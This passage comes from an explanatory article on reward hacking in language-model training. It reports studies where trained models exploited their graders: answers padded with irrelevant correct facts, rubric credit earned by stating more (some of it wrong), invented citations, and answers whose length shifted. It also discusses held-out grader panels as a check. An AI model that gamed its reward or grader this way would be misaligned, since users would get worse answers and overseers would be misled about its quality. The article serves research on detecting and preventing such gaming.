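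Another approach is to adjust the reward during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaled rewards, the average was 1,178 tokens and the score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

The right amount of correction is hard to find. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a mathematics grader that was biased towards short answers, and calls such a bias "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". Training shortened answers by 35% without a correction and lengthened them by 34% with the full correction. The correction probably overshot because long answers were also more often wrong, so it removed some real information about correctness.

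Penalising length to correct for style can also make the substance worse. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the model was trained without the penalty. The researchers conclude that the penalty redirected the training pressure from length to confidence. Part of the rise in confidence may have a simpler cause, since hedges add words and a model penalised for length may drop them.

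They also prove that a score on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. This is because the trained model may write answers unlike any of them. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend training at least two different models with the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers as well as correctness.

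### Rewarding facts in long answers

A reward based on claim checking measures substance directly, but a model can still raise its precision by saying less. In an early stage of the work for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate whichever of its own answers had the highest precision, and the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

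For reinforcement learning they therefore used a reward with three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

VeriScore counts the supported claims, *F*, and all claims, *T*. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
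|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In this experiment, rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed. One reason may be the "+ 1" in the formula, which gives an answer with one claim a score of 0.5 and an answer with ten claims a score of 0.91, even when every claim is true. The problem was that answers could include irrelevant facts. In an early run, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term made this problem worse while improving both precision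 and the number of supported claims. A developer who looked only at those two scores would therefore have chosen the least helpful model in the table.

Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model and dropped the detail term. They trained with a faster version of VeriScore and a small judge, then ran the final tests with the original VeriScore and GPT-4o. Changing graders gives some protection against overfitting to one of them, but both versions of VeriScore check claims in much the same way, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

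*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tests a stricter reward that gives 0 if any sentence is unsupported and 1 otherwise. A refusal to answer could score 1, so the paper also tests rewards for covering required and optional points listed for each question. Under these rewards, facts about immigration law earn nothing unless the question calls for them.

### Training on a rubric

Rubrics score each quality separately, but a model can exploit them too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a separate panel that played no part in training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all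 three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New credits the panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits from the judge with 83% agreement were wrong by the panel's standard, though that agreement rate may be good enough for a rough ranking. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion, such as one that gave a drug's dose but not the daily maximum. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger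 judge was still improving at the end.

The stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in this part of the study, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Scores for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by stating something, so the model scored higher by stating more, and some of what it added was wrong.

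Several recent proposals address this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. It also describes another method that randomly drops some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) rewards the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, where precision is the share of an answer's content that is both correct and necessary. With equal weights, an answer with 80% coverage and 40% precision scores 0.53, and one with 70% coverage and 90% precision scores 0.79, whereas coverage alone would favour the first. This reward seems the most direct answer to the fault Mahmoud and colleagues found, although it depends on a judge to decide what is necessary.

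### Are invented citations a form of reward hacking?

If graders reward answers that look well sourced without checking that the sources exist, training might teach models to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but little-cited works, and a third had no correct citation.

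Twelve open models answered them, one from each of four training stages in three model families. The first stage produces base models, which have learned only to continue text. The second teaches them to imitate example answers, and the last two use preferences or rewards.

The first hypothesis was that models would invent more citations as training progressed, with the steepest rise for little-cited works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. On questions about these works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but this rise was not significantly steeper than for well-known works. With only twelve models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated rise was then slightly less steep for little-cited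 works than for well-known ones.

The second hypothesis, that asking for citations would increase invention more in trained models than in base models, was clearly right. The share rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, which mostly stopped citing anything. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect. The only base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a trained model, so the fall does not occur in all base models.

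A further test used a simple preference model trained on visible features of citations, such as their number and format, but not on whether they were real. The model chose the trained models' answers 86% of the time, but only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader who doesn't check whether citations are real would therefore reward these models for citing more, not for making their citations look more scholarly.

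The study's automatic verifier, which searched scholarly and legal databases, matched human labels on only 46% of 50 citations. It couldn't distinguish nonexistent sources from real ones missing from its databases. A judge with web access raised the figure to 96%, but accepting every citation would have scored 88%, because 88% of the sample was real. On a harder sample of 150, the combined system's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for accepting everything.

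The verifier's approvals were also unreliable. Only 12 of 20 were correct, so Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 citations. After the recheck, the gap between trained and base models in their response to the request for citations grew from 33.5 to 47.8 points, but its direction did not change. Naboulsi alone supplied all the human labels.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since a model that was only following instructions would also produce more citations when asked. Most of the increase in invented citations also came before any reward, which is evidence against rewards as the main cause. The odds of an invented citation were 10 times the base models' after the imitation stage and 17 times after preference training. However, the example answers the models imitated may themselves have reflected a taste for citations.

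### Keeping some graders out of training

These cases are a good reason to reserve some graders for evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues kept a panel of graders out of training and used it to find false gains in the training judge's scores. OpenAI lacked such a check in April 2025 because its user trial relied on the same kind of feedback as the new reward.

A grader kept out of training helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the grader used in training. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues took no part in training, but the models still misled them because the training rewards imitated human judgment. Similarly, if both graders favor confident answers, the second will repeat the first one's error. It is better to hold out a different method, such as having specialists check facts by hand, than another grader of the same kind.

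The panel needed three calls to expensive models for every criterion at every check. A developer who reserves the best grader for evaluation also has to train on a worse one, and on HealthBench the model trained with the stronger judge ended up better. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it is to write the same answers without it. In their runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and stopped improving at about the same time.

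A reserved grader also loses its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model, because this favours versions that happen to benefit from the grader's flaws. Meta used Arena this way before releasing Llama 4 Maverick. To limit the problem, developers should use the reserved grader rarely and replace its questions often.

An experiment could measure how much of the separation lasts through training. Researchers would train identical copies of one model, each on a different reward: a preference score, the same score with style control, an accuracy grade alone, and accuracy combined with coverage. For citations, they would reward one copy for the number of sources and another only for sources that exist and support the claim. They would need to run each version several times and repeat the whole experiment with a second model.

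At regular intervals, specialists who didn't know which reward a model had trained on would check a sample of its answers for errors and omissions. If the training grader's accuracy score rose by 20 points and the specialists' by 15, three-quarters of the gain would be real. If that share fell during training, it would show that the model was learning to exploit the grader. At each stage, the researchers would also give the grader plain and polished versions of the same answers to see whether style affected its scores more as the model changed.
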